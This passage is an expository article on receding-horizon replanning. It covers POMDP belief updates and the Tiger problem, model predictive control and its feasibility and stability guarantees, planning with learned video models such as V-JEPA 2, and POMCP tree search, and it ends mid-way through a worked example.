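# Receding-horizon replanning in place of a complete contingent plan

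## The planning loop and the plan it never writes

Receding-horizon replanning is a way of choosing actions one at a time when the future is uncertain. A program looks a fixed number of steps ahead, executes only the first action of the best course it finds, observes the result, and plans again. A contingent plan instead specifies in advance an action for every possible observation along the way. Contingent plans grow exponentially with the length of the task, so people rarely write them for long tasks. Chess programs replan at every move, and Ye, Somani and colleagues (2016), in *DESPOT*, ran a replanner in real time on a self-driving golf cart among pedestrians.

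Not writing a complete plan saves work, but it leaves anyone who must judge the system before it runs without a list of what it will do in each situation. The system works that out only when it gets there.

### Hidden states and beliefs

A state is a description of the world at one moment that includes everything relevant to the decision. The agent (the robot or program that acts) often cannot see the state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a robot in an office building that has a map but sometimes overshoots its turns and sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. The robot's true position is the state, and each sensor reading is an observation, which is related to the state only by some probability.

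The standard model of this predicament is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a set of observations, and three functions:

- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′.
- O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observation o when action a has led to state s′.
- R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s.

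"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The aim is to maximize the expected total reward, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Since the agent cannot see the state, it works from a belief: a probability for each possible state, given all the actions and observations so far. The word suggests psychology, but a belief here is just a list of numbers that add up to one. Suppose the belief is b, the agent takes action a, and observation o arrives. Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′:

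b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × [ Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ] ÷ Pr(o | b, a)

The sum uses the old belief to compute the probability that the action leads to s′, adding up all the ways of getting there. The factor in front weights s′ by how likely the observation is in that state. Dividing by the overall probability of the observation makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four squares and a goal on the third. A robot starts with a probability of one third of being on each of the other three squares, and one move in ten goes the wrong way. After it moves east and does not see the goal, the probabilities for squares one, two and four are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the probability for square four rises to 0.736. The robot's sensor cannot tell these three squares apart, so all of this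 information came from knowing which way it tried to move and not seeing the goal.

A correctly computed belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that nothing else in the history of actions and observations would improve the next decision. An agent can therefore discard the history and keep only the belief. This holds only if T and O describe the world correctly. If they don't, the beliefs will be wrong even if the arithmetic is correct.

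### Look ahead, act once, update

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every belief. Written out over a fixed number of steps, it becomes what Kaelbling and colleagues call a policy tree. The tree starts with an action, which has one branch for each observation that could follow, and each branch leads to another action, until the steps run out. A policy tree is the simplest form of contingent plan, and an agent that has one can act without any further planning.

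A receding-horizon planner never produces that tree for the whole task. It runs a loop instead, which Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2014), in *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs*, set out in a generic form that covers most of the planners in their survey:

1. Put the current belief at the root of a new tree. Under it, add a branch for each action, and under each action a branch for each observation that could follow, with the updated belief at its end. Continue down to a chosen depth, the horizon.
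2. Estimate the value of the beliefs at the bottom of this belief tree, and carry the estimates up to the root.
3. Execute the action with the highest value at the root.
4. Receive the real observation, compute the new belief by Bayes' rule, and start again.

The rule for carrying values upwards is Bellman's equation, where R(b, a) is the reward of action a averaged over the belief:

V(b) = maxₐ [ R(b, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

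The planner takes the maximum value where the agent chooses and the average where the outcome depends on chance. It therefore accounts for contingencies and, within its horizon, works out what it would do after each one, but it doesn't commit to any of those later choices.

Once the real observation arrives, most of the tree concerns events that did not happen. Some planners delete the whole tree. Others keep the subtree that matches the observation and resume the search there, as Ross and colleagues note. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, points out that discarding the results often loses little, because when there are very many states, the agent is unlikely to return to the same one soon.

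The loop remains in use. In *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning*, Hoerger, Sudrajat and Kurniawati (2025) moved the whole search onto a graphics processor and ran up to 60,000 simulations in parallel, but their method still plans from the current belief, executes one action, observes and updates the belief. *VOiLA* (2026) describes the field in the same terms.

### Two doors and a tiger

Kaelbling and colleagues also supplied the field's most popular toy problem. An agent faces two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a reward. Opening the reward door scores +10, and opening the tiger door scores −100. The agent may also listen, which scores −1 and correctly indicates the tiger's door 85% of the time. In the original, opening a door resets the game and places the tiger at random again. In the simpler version used here, opening a door ends the game.

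The belief is a single number p, the probability that the tiger is on the left, and it starts at 0.5. Opening either door then has an expected reward of −45, the average of +10 and −100. Listening has a reward of −1, so a planner that looks only one step ahead listens.

Suppose it hears the tiger on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so the update is only a reweighting: 0.5 × 0.85 against 0.5 × 0.15, which gives p = 0.85. Opening the right-hand door now has a value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. That is a great improvement and still worse than −1, so the planner listens again. A second sound from the left gives

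p = 0.85² ÷ (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.7225 ÷ 0.745 ≈ 0.97

and the right-hand door is now worth about +6.7. The planner opens it.

| Sounds so far | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Value of opening the better door | One-step choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | −45 | listen |
| left | 0.85 | −6.5 | listen |
| left, left | 0.97 | +6.7 | open the right-hand door |
| left, right | 0.50 | −45 | listen |

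The last row shows what would have happened if the second sound had come from the other side. The two clues would have cancelled, leaving the agent where it started but with 2 fewer points. In the actual run, the planner never had to decide what to do after conflicting clues.

When the agent opens a door at 0.97, the tiger is still behind it about three times in a hundred, and the agent loses 100 even though the planner made no mistake by its own criterion. A planner that searches more than one step ahead can favour listening a third time, even at 0.97.

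### The size of the plan that nobody wrote

With two possible observations after every action, a policy tree for ten steps has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 decision points. A tree for thirty steps has about a billion, of which a single run visits thirty. The number of sequences covered by lookahead also grows exponentially, but with the depth of the search rather than the length of the task. Tiger has three actions and two observations, so a search three steps deep covers 6³ = 216 sequences per decision, or about 6,500 over thirty decisions.

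A tree is larger than it needs to be, though, because many of its branches lead to the same belief and could share their continuation, so the comparison slightly overstates the loop's advantage. Kaelbling and colleagues found that in the resetting version of Tiger, for an agent that starts with no idea where the tiger is, the optimal policy over an unlimited future can be written as a small graph. The agent listens until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than the other, then opens the door on the other side. To follow the graph, it only has to track its current place in the graph, not a belief. When they lowered the accuracy of listening from 85% to 65%, the required lead rose to five and the graph grew. No known formula bounds the size of the best such graph from the size of the problem, so nobody can count on a compact plan before looking for one.

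### A policy all the same

A receding-horizon planner has an implicit policy. It returns an action for any belief it is given, and this function from beliefs to actions fully meets the definition of a policy. It governs the system's behaviour as surely as a written-out tree would. For the one-step Tiger planner, the policy fits on one line: open the right-hand door if p is above 0.9, open the left-hand door if p is below 0.1, and otherwise listen.

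Such a summary is practical only for tiny problems. With two states, the possible beliefs form a line segment, and a person can find the points at which the choice changes. With a thousand states, the beliefs fill a space of 999 dimensions, and Ye and colleagues report running their planner on problems with up to 10⁵⁶ states. One can query such a planner at any belief but cannot list its answers for all of them. In *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning*, Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2021) explain that methods for analysing an explicit policy cannot be applied to the planner they study, because it computes its policy only for the beliefs it encounters.

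For many planners, the implicit policy is a probability distribution over actions that depends on the time limit and the machine as well as the belief. Mazzi and colleagues study one such planner, POMCP, which Silver and Veness introduced in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*. POMCP evaluates actions by random simulation until a timer runs out. Two searches from the same belief can return different actions because they draw different random numbers. A faster computer fits more simulations into the same time, so an identical program can follow a different policy on different hardware. If a planner keeps part of the search tree from earlier steps, its policy also depends on that tree.

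The time limit can greatly affect a planner's results, as Hoerger and colleagues found when they ran several planners on one laptop and varied only the planning time per step. In one task, a robot crosses a partly unknown grid of 13 by 13 cells, earning 20 for reaching the goal and losing 1 for each collision. Over 200 trials at each setting, the DESPOT planner of Ye and colleagues averaged a discounted reward of 0.3 with a hundredth of a second per step and 8.7 with a full second. POMCP improved only from −2.1 to −0.5. But in another task, where two robots collect rocks and a planner has 625 joint actions to compare, POMCP went from −588.3 to +6.7 over the same range of times. Hoerger and colleagues were testing their own planner against these two, which is a reason for some care about the ranking. Comparing each planner with itself is more informative, because the algorithm and the task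 stayed the same, so differences this large mean that the actions changed.

### What the loop does not escape

Replanning removes the need to write the plan, but it does not make each decision easy. When the agent can see the state, computing an optimal policy takes time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the problem becomes PSPACE-complete when the state is partially observed and the number of steps is finite. This puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and theorists expect that no efficient algorithm exists for it. Ross and colleagues note that with an unlimited number of steps the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case, however long it runs.

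In the worst case, finding only the best first action is no easier than finding the whole policy. Any POMDP can be given one extra option at the start, which is to take a fixed reward and stop. It is best to decline this option exactly when the original problem's optimal value is greater than the reward. A fast method for finding exact first actions could therefore also quickly decide whether a POMDP's optimal value exceeds a given amount, which is already known to be hard.

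Requiring the plan to be short doesn't solve the problem either. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that finding the best small policy is complete for NP^PP, a class that theorists also believe is intractable. Even calculating the expected reward of a given small policy is hard in general.

These statements describe the worst case, and many particular problems are easy (Tiger can be solved with pencil and paper). Still, a general-purpose planner has to approximate. It can cut the tree off at a modest depth and estimate the value of the rest, sample a few observations and ignore the others, or focus its search on the branches that seem most likely to change the decision. It then returns the best action it found with those shortcuts in the time it had. The loop itself does not establish how close that action is to optimal.

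### Planning before acting, or during

Researchers call the two approaches offline and online planning. An offline planner computes a policy before the agent acts, while an online planner computes each action when the agent needs it, usually in a receding-horizon loop.

The main argument for planning online is that the problem is smaller. An offline planner must prepare for every belief the agent might come to hold, while an online planner considers only those reachable from the current one, usually a far smaller set. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) puts the practical limit of offline planning at perhaps hundreds or low thousands of reachable beliefs. The other argument is that the environment may change. According to Ross and colleagues, a small change in how the environment behaves can force an offline planner to recompute its whole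 policy, which may take hours or days. Some online planners simply use the new model or reward function from the next step onwards.

The offline planner also has advantages, and the first is speed at the moment of action. It has already done its search, so it only has to look up an answer or follow an arrow in a graph. An online planner must search at every step and may have only a fraction of a second to do it. In their chapter, Sutton and Barto recommend planning at decision time for applications such as chess, where a program may have seconds or minutes for a move, and computing a policy beforehand where responses must come quickly.

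The offline planner also produces a policy that people can inspect. A reviewer can read the small Tiger graph in a minute and see that the agent never opens a door after hearing only one sound. For larger problems, the policy is often a set of vectors, each with an action attached. The agent multiplies each vector by its belief and takes the action whose vector gives the highest total. Ten thousand vectors would be impractical to read, and with exact methods their number can grow exponentially. But they are all available before the agent moves, they do not depend on the computer's speed, and a program can search them for beliefs at which the policy takes an undesirable action. Inspecting the policy does not check the model behind it. If listening is really right only 65% of the time, an agent following a graph computed for 85% opens doors too soon, even though the graph looks just as sound.

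In practice, planners combine the two approaches. Ross and colleagues favour computing a rough policy offline and using its values as the estimates at the bottom of the online search tree. A short search can then make a better decision than the rough policy would alone. The offline part can still be inspected, but the actions come from the search.

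## Model predictive control: optimise a sequence, execute its first step

Model predictive control (MPC) runs the same loop but leaves out the belief tree's branches for possible observations. At each step, the planner searches for one fixed sequence of actions, as if the model's prediction were certain to come true. Control engineers use MPC for many machines, and Grüne counts it among the most popular modern control methods in industry in *Nominal Model Predictive Control*.

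### The problem at each step

Control engineers call an action an input, written u, and they minimize a cost instead of maximizing a reward. In the basic version of MPC, the controller knows the state x exactly, and the model is a function f without any randomness, so that the next state is f(x, u). The engineer also supplies:

- a stage cost ℓ(x, u) for each step, typically for distance from a target and for effort;
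- a terminal cost F(x) on the last predicted state, which stands in for everything that happens later;
- constraints on inputs and states, such as the range of a valve or the highest safe temperature;
- often a terminal set, in which the last predicted state must lie.

At each step, the controller looks for the N inputs u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1} that minimize

J = ℓ(x₀, u₀) + ℓ(x₁, u₁) + … + ℓ(x_{N−1}, u_{N−1}) + F(x_N)

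Here x₀ is the current state, and the model generates the other states from it. The controller applies u₀ and discards the other N − 1 inputs, or keeps them only as a first guess for the next search. One step later it solves the same problem from the new state, again looking N steps ahead.

Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl (2017), in *Model Predictive Control*, work through a system small enough to check by hand. The next state is x + u, the input lies between −1 and 1, the stage cost is half of x² + u², the terminal cost is half of x², and the horizon is two steps. From x = 10 the best sequence is −1, −1. From x = 1 it is −0.6, −0.2, with predicted states of 0.4 and 0.2. The controller applies −0.6 and reaches 0.4, as predicted. It then replans and applies −0.24 instead of the planned −0.2, because the new horizon extends one step further into the future.

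### From chemical plants to a general theory

Propoi proposed a form of MPC in 1963, and Lee and Markus described the loop in a 1967 book on optimal control. Computers were too slow for the method to have much effect until the 1970s, when engineers began to use it in chemical plants. The plants suited MPC because, as Grüne notes, they change slowly, which left time to solve an optimization problem between inputs. Papers by Richalet and colleagues in 1978 and by Cutler and Ramaker in 1980 helped spread MPC through the process industries, where it now has thousands of applications.

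Engineers used model predictive control before its theory was well developed. A controller that minimizes cost over a finite horizon can drive a system away from its target, because the cost does not cover what happens after the last step. Early researchers mostly studied how the choice of horizon affected simple linear systems without constraints. In the late 1980s, Keerthi and Gilbert proved that constrained nonlinear systems would settle if every plan had to end exactly at the target. Others replaced that requirement with a terminal set and a matching terminal cost. In a 2000 review, Mayne, Rawlings, Rao and Scokaert reduced these results to a short list of conditions, which Rawlings and colleagues develop at length in their textbook.

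### Where the feedback comes from

The sequences that an MPC controller computes include no instructions for what to do if something goes wrong. The controller still responds to events, because the first input of each sequence depends on the state from which the search began. Engineers call the rule that maps each state to its first input the control law, and it is the controller's implicit policy.

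When the model is exact, only one future can follow each choice, so a single optimized sequence without branches gives the same first input as a fully computed policy. MPC therefore never needs the whole control law, which Rawlings and colleagues note is usually intractable to compute for systems with constraints and many state variables.

They show the value of replanning by adding an unknown disturbance between −1 and 1 to each step of the x + u system and removing the input limit. The planner ignores the disturbance. From x = 1, its best three inputs are about −0.62, −0.23 and −0.08. If it applies all three without measuring the state again, the final state can lie anywhere from −2.9 to 3.1, a spread of 6. If it measures the state after each step and solves again for the remaining steps, the range is −1.6 to 1.8, a spread of 3.4. Over N steps, the spread is 2N without new measurements,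 but never grows much beyond 3.2 with them. The planner used the same faulty model both times, so the improvement comes entirely from measuring and solving again.

Sensors in a real plant rarely measure the whole state, so a state estimator reconstructs it from past inputs and measurements. The best known, the Kalman filter, applies Bayes' rule to linear systems with normally distributed noise and represents the belief about the state by a mean and a covariance matrix. In principle, the controller should plan over the whole belief, but that is much harder, so engineers commonly have it treat a single best estimate as the true state, a shortcut known as certainty equivalence. This is optimal for linear systems with quadratic costs, normally distributed noise and no constraints, but Rawlings and colleagues warn that it may be neither optimal nor stable when the system is nonlinear and constrained.

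### Running out of legal moves

Replanning cannot help a controller that has already reached a state with no acceptable continuation. In one example system, the next state is 2x + u, where x is the current state and u is a control input between −1 and 1. The state must not exceed 3, and the objective is to make it as large as possible. A planner that looks one step ahead starts at x = 0.5.

The controller chooses u = 1 and reaches 2. It then has to apply u = −1 to stay within the limit, and reaches 3. The lowest state it can reach next is 2 × 3 − 1 = 5, which exceeds the limit, so the optimization problem has no solution and the controller has no input to apply.

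The first move had already made this unavoidable. Once x is above 1, even the strongest braking input leads to 2x − 1, which doubles the distance above 1. A longer horizon alone doesn't solve the problem. If the planner looks three steps ahead and maximizes the sum of the predicted states, it plans to move through 1.5, 2 and 3, which are all legal. Once it has moved to 1.5, the lowest states it can reach in the next three steps are 2, 3 and 5, so it has no legal three-step plan. With this objective, the same thing happens at any finite horizon, because the best plan always ends at the limit and the planner ignores what happens after that.

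If every prediction must now end at x ≤ 1, the one-step planner applies u = 0 and moves from 0.5 to 1. It then applies u = −1, which keeps it at 1 and can be repeated indefinitely. It gives up the higher values of 2 and 3, which it could have held only briefly.

The states up to 1 make a suitable terminal set because from each one some legal input keeps the system in the set. The input u = −1 always works, because if x is at most 1, so is 2x − 1. The states up to 2 would not be suitable, since from x = 2 every legal input takes the system to at least 3.

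### Always having a legal sequence

With a terminal set of this kind, one successful optimization is enough to guarantee that all the later ones have a solution:

1. The controller finds a legal sequence of N inputs that ends at a state x_N in the terminal set.
2. It applies the first input. If the model is exact, the system arrives at the predicted state x₁.
3. The other N − 1 inputs are still legal from x₁, and they still lead to x_N.
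4. From x_N, some legal input keeps the system in the terminal set. Adding it to the end gives a legal sequence of N inputs from the new state.

The same argument applies at every later step, a property engineers call recursive feasibility. In the doubling system with a two-step horizon, the first plan from 0.5 is 0, −1. After the controller applies 0, the leftover input is −1, and appending the safe input −1 gives the sequence −1, −1. This guarantees at least one feasible sequence, though the controller can search for a better one.

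Recursive feasibility guarantees that if the first optimisation has a solution, every later one will too, even though the future inputs are not fixed in advance. To establish it, a reviewer has to check the model, the terminal set and the first optimisation. It is harder to determine in advance the states from which the first optimisation will have a solution. Rawlings and colleagues note that this set of states usually cannot be computed for problems of industrial size, so engineers have to estimate it by simulation.

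### Why the cost keeps falling

A system can obey every constraint without ever reaching its target. The proof that it does reach the target uses the same sequence, made up of the leftover inputs followed by a safe one, and compares costs.

Suppose that the stage cost is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. The terminal cost must also satisfy a condition. At every state x in the terminal set, some legal input u must keep the system in the set and satisfy

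F(f(x, u)) − F(x) ≤ −ℓ(x, u)

In words, a safe step must reduce the terminal cost by at least as much as the step itself costs.

Let V(x) be the lowest total cost that the optimization can achieve from x. After one step, the controller could use the leftover inputs and append the safe one. This sequence no longer includes the cost of the first step, ℓ(x, u₀). The appended step adds its own stage cost but reduces the terminal cost by at least the same amount, so it adds nothing overall. The new optimum can only be as good or better:

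V(next state) ≤ V(x) − ℓ(x, u₀)

The optimal cost therefore falls at every step until the system reaches the target. Since it cannot fall below zero, the reductions must shrink towards zero, which happens only if the state approaches the target. A quantity that falls in this way is called a Lyapunov function, and it behaves much like the energy of a pendulum that friction brings to rest.

The x + u system gives a numerical check, with the states from −1 to 1 as the terminal set, −x as the safe input and x² as the terminal cost. A safe step costs x² and reduces the terminal cost from x² to zero, so the condition holds. From x = 2 with a two-step horizon, the best inputs are −1 and −2/3, and the total cost is 3.33, including 2.50 for the first step. The leftover input and the appended one together cost 0.83. Solving again from the new state, x = 1, gives a cost of 0.81, slightly below the guaranteed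 bound.

The proof also assumes that the model and the costs are continuous, the inputs are bounded, the stage cost grows with distance from the target, and the optimal cost is small near the target. It further assumes that the optimizer finds the true minimum, which is often unrealistic for nonlinear systems because the search may stop at a local minimum. In a variant called suboptimal MPC, the search starts from the leftover sequence with its safe input and only has to return a sequence that is no worse, so the proof still holds.

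Some controllers have no terminal set or terminal cost. They can still be stable if the horizon is long enough, and Grüne gives a formula for how long that is. Suppose that the best total cost over any number of steps up to N is at most γ times the cheapest possible stage cost at the starting state. If the same γ applies throughout, stability follows when

α = 1 − (γ − 1)^N ÷ [γ^(N−1) − (γ − 1)^(N−1)]

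is positive. For γ = 3, a horizon of three steps gives α = −0.6, which proves nothing. Four steps give 0.16, and ten give 0.95. The larger α is, the closer the controller is guaranteed to come to the best achievable cost over an unlimited future. The engineer still has to establish γ for the system in question, and that can be difficult.

### When the model is wrong

The proofs of recursive feasibility and falling cost both assume the system arrives where the model predicted. In the doubling system, for example, suppose a small disturbance pushes x to 1.01 while the controller is holding it at 1. No legal input can bring it back to 1, so the optimization immediately has no solution. Even with the strongest braking, x exceeds 3 eight steps later.

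Many MPC controllers tolerate small errors without any special design, but some do not. Rawlings and colleagues reproduce an example by Teel in which the controller brings a two-dimensional system to its target within two steps from any starting point, but an arbitrarily small constant disturbance makes the system drift away without limit.

Tube MPC handles errors of a known maximum size. The controller plans as if the system were undisturbed, then adds a correction proportional to the difference between the real state and the planned one. This keeps the real state within a band around the plan, called the tube. The planner uses tighter constraints so that the real system satisfies the original constraints wherever it is in the tube.

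Suppose disturbances of up to 0.1 in either direction affect the doubling system, and the correction is −2 times the deviation from the plan. This cancels the doubling of any existing error, so the real state is always within 0.1 of the plan. The correction may use up to 0.2 of the available input, which leaves the planner a range of −0.8 to 0.8. The highest state it can hold is now 0.8, and the real state stays between 0.7 and 0.9. This reduces performance somewhat but adds a margin that the controller previously lacked.

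Designers could instead make the planner check every possible sequence of disturbances, or give it a branch for each one, but the problem then grows quickly. Rawlings and colleagues estimate that checking the sequences can require more than a million constraints in process control. Tube MPC does most of its extra computation before operation and then runs about as fast as ordinary MPC. If the state is only estimated, a second tube can cover the estimator's error. The guarantee still depends on the assumed limits, and a disturbance of 0.2 could push the doubling system out of its tube and beyond recovery.

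### Writing the controller out

When the model and constraints are linear and the cost is quadratic, engineers can write out the implicit policy in full. Bemporad, Morari, Dua and Pistikopoulos showed in 2002 how to solve such a problem for all states in advance, an approach now known as explicit MPC. The controller is then a table of regions of the state space, each with a simple formula for the input.

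At the optimum, some constraints are active, meaning the solution lies exactly at their limits, and the others have no effect. As long as the same constraints stay active, the best inputs satisfy a set of linear equations, so they change linearly with the state. A new region, with its own formula, begins where the set of active constraints changes. *YANNs* (2025), which represents such piecewise linear functions exactly as neural networks, describes the regions as non-overlapping polytopes (shapes with flat sides). *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Constrained Linear Systems* (2022) explains that, while running, the controller only has to find the region that contains the current state and apply its formula.

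Rawlings and colleagues derive the complete solution for the x + u system with its original costs and a two-step horizon:

| State x | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| below −3 | 1 | 1 |
| −3 to −5/3 | 1 | −(1 + x)/2 |
| −5/3 to 5/3 | −3x/5 | −x/5 |
| 5/3 to 3 | −1 | (1 − x)/2 |
| above 3 | −1 | −1 |

The full sequence needs five regions, but the controller executes only the first input, which needs three. A reviewer can read the resulting policy in a few seconds: the controller pushes down with full force when x is above 5/3, pushes up with full force when x is below −5/3, and applies −3x/5 in between.

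With a horizon of three steps, the full sequence for the same system has seven regions, and each further step adds two. The count grows this slowly because the state is a single number, so the regions are intervals on a line. When the state has several components, the regions are polyhedra that meet along many faces. *The Critical Line Algorithm and the Constrained LASSO* (2026) points out that finding and ordering them raises problems that do not arise on a line.

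For a system with one input and a horizon of N steps, the table could have up to roughly 3^N entries, because the input at each step of the optimal sequence is at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between. That is 9 combinations for two steps, 59,049 for ten and about 200 trillion for thirty. Many combinations never occur (only five of the nine do in the example), but constraints on the state can add others. An engineer can reasonably hope to store the whole table for a system with a few state variables and a short horizon, but the controller of a large plant has to keep solving its problem one state at a time.

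Nonlinear systems generally have no such table, and their control laws may contain jumps. Rawlings and colleagues give an example with two state variables, where the input u changes the first by u and the second by u³. A positive input moves the system away from the target at zero when both variables are positive, as does a negative input when both are negative. An input of zero leaves the system where it is. A successful controller must therefore use negative inputs in the first region and positive ones in the second, and jump between them somewhere without passing through zero. Testing such a controller at two neighbouring states may reveal little about the states between them. For linear systems with linear constraints and a unique optimum, the control law has no jumps.

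### Planning with a learned model

In process control, engineers usually build the model from physics or from measurements of the plant. Recent robots use the same loop with a neural network as the model. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a Meta system that first learned from more than a million hours of internet video. The researchers then trained a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with the arm's movements. Given an image and a proposed movement, this network predicts a compressed description of the next image, known as a representation, rather than its pixels.

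A person sets the task by supplying a picture of the desired result. The planner looks for movements that minimise the distance between the model's predicted representation and the representation of the goal picture. It samples several hundred candidate movements, keeps the best, samples again around those, and repeats this ten times. After each movement, the planner starts again from a new camera image.

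The researchers tested the system on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials of each task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded demonstrations and does not plan.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
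| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

Each percentage comes from only twenty trials, so it is uncertain. The 80% success rate for placing a cup is consistent with a true rate from about 56% to 94%. The advantage over Octo on that task is too large to be explained by chance.

Computing time also mattered. The researchers ran the same kind of search with Cosmos, a video-generation model. Planning each movement took four minutes with Cosmos and 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2-AC. At four minutes each, the movements needed to pick up and place one object would take more than an hour. In one laboratory, Cosmos succeeded in none of the pick-and-place trials, while V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 80% of the trials with a cup and 50% of those with a box.

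In this comparison both planners looked only one movement ahead. For the pick-and-place tasks, people supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, and the system switched from one to the next after a fixed number of steps. The longer plan therefore came from people. The researchers acknowledge that without these pictures the robot would have to look further ahead. That is difficult because prediction errors accumulate with each step and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially. The researchers also had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

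The stability theory is of little help here, because the experiments used no terminal set and nobody has shown that the learned model's errors stay within a known limit, as tube MPC would require. The closest equivalent to a falling cost was observed in three reaching tasks, where the arm came closer to its goal at every step and finished within 4 cm of it. The researchers did limit each movement to about 13 cm, because the model had seen few larger ones in training.

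Work in 2026 has kept the loop and concentrated on improving the model and the cost function. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes the performance of earlier such planners as promising but limited. *RoboJEPA* (2026) keeps the V-JEPA video network unchanged and trains the predictor on a much larger mixture of robot demonstrations. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of such models, covers an attempt to make the predictor probabilistic so it can represent several possible outcomes of the same movement. Researchers have so far studied that version only in theory and in toy experiments.

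## POMCP: searching a tree of simulated histories

An agent that can collect information before it commits, as in Tiger, needs the observation branches that model predictive control leaves out. A full belief tree has far too many of these branches, so planners for large POMDPs build only a random sample of the tree. The best known is POMCP (partially observable Monte Carlo planning), which Silver and Veness published in 2010. "Monte Carlo" means estimating something from random samples.

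### How little of the tree a planner needs

Sampling the tree is older than POMCP. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, assumed that the agent can see the state and that the planner has a simulator. The simulator is a program that takes a state and an action and returns a randomly drawn next state and a reward. From the current state, their planner calls the simulator C times for each action. It repeats this from every sampled state, down to a depth of H steps. It then computes values from the bottom of the tree up with Bellman's equation, using the average of the C samples in place of the exact expectation.

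With k actions, the work grows as (kC)^H, which does not depend on the number of states. An action may have a million possible outcomes, but the planner only needs their average value, and a modest sample estimates an average well however large the population is. Kearns and colleagues proved that with large enough C and H, the planner comes within any chosen distance of the optimal expected reward from every state at once. The guarantee covers the whole policy implicit in the planner, and they describe the planner and its simulator as a compact representation of that policy.

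The number of simulator calls grows exponentially with the planning depth. Suppose there are two actions, rewards lie between −1 and 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the planner must come within 1 of the optimal value, which is at most 10. The formulas in the proof then require a depth of 79 and about 55 billion samples of each action at every node, so the number of simulator calls has more than 800 digits. Anyone who uses the method has to choose much smaller numbers and lose the proof's guarantee. A better algorithm cannot avoid exponential growth with depth in general. Kearns and colleagues show this with a binary tree of depth H that has a single reward at a randomly chosen leaf. A planner that knows the tree only through a simulator has to search a large share of the 2^H leaves to find the reward.

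Sparse sampling also simulates hopeless actions as often as promising ones. POMCP concentrates its simulations on the actions that have done well so far.

### One simulation, step by step

Each node in POMCP's tree stands for a history h, the sequence of actions and observations that leads to it. The node stores the number of visits N(h), the average return V(h) of the simulations that passed through it, and the sampled states, or particles, that those simulations were in at the time. POMCP repeats the following until a timer runs out:

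1. Draw a particle from the current belief and treat it as the true state for this simulation.
2. At each node already in the tree, choose the action a with the highest value of V(ha) + c √( ln N(h) ÷ N(ha) ), where ha means the history h followed by a.
3. Give the state and the action to the simulator, which returns a next state, an observation and a reward. Follow the branch for that observation.
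4. On reaching a history that is not yet in the tree, add one node for it.
5. Continue from there with a default policy, such as random actions, until the task ends or the discount makes further rewards negligible. This part is the rollout.
6. For every node on the path, add up the discounted rewards from that point onwards and update the averages.

POMCP then executes the action with the highest average at the root, ignoring the bonus. When the real observation arrives, the node for that action and observation becomes the new root. POMCP keeps everything beneath it and deletes the rest of the tree.

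The formula in step 2, known as UCB1, comes from research on gamblers choosing between slot machines. Its first term favours actions that have given high rewards, and its second is a bonus for actions that the search has rarely tried. The constant c sets the balance between the two. If c is too small, the search settles on whatever did well in the first few attempts. An untried action has an infinite bonus, so the search tries every action at a node once before it tries any of them again. With a hundred actions, this takes up the first hundred visits to the node. *POrTAL* (2025), which proposes a different planner for robots, describes the effort needed to narrow the search as one of POMCP's main limitations.

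The choice in step 2 depends only on the history, not on the particle. The particle specifies where the tiger is, so a search that used it to choose actions would never need to listen. The default policy must also choose actions from the history alone.

### Seven simulations of Tiger

The version of Tiger in which opening a door ends the game is small enough to follow by hand. This example uses no discounting, a default policy that opens a door at random, and a c of 110, the difference between the best and worst outcomes of opening a door. Silver and Veness also set c from the difference between high and low returns. The random draws below are one possible sequence.

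| Simulation | Tiger | First action | What follows | Return | New average for that action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | listen | hears left; rollout opens right | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | right | open left | reward | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | right | open right | tiger | −100 | −100 |
| 4 | left | open left | tiger | −100 | −45 |
| 5 | right | listen | hears right; rollout opens right | −101 | −46 |
| 6 | left | open left | tiger | −100 | −63.3 |
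| 7 | left | listen | hears left; search tries opening right | 9 | −27.7 |

The first three simulations each try a different action. Before simulation 5, listening scores 9 + 110 × √(ln 4 ÷ 1) ≈ 138.5, opening the left-hand door scores −45 + 110 × √(ln 4 ÷ 2) ≈ 46.6, and opening the right-hand door scores −100 + 129.5 = 29.5. The search therefore selects listening, which has the highest score.

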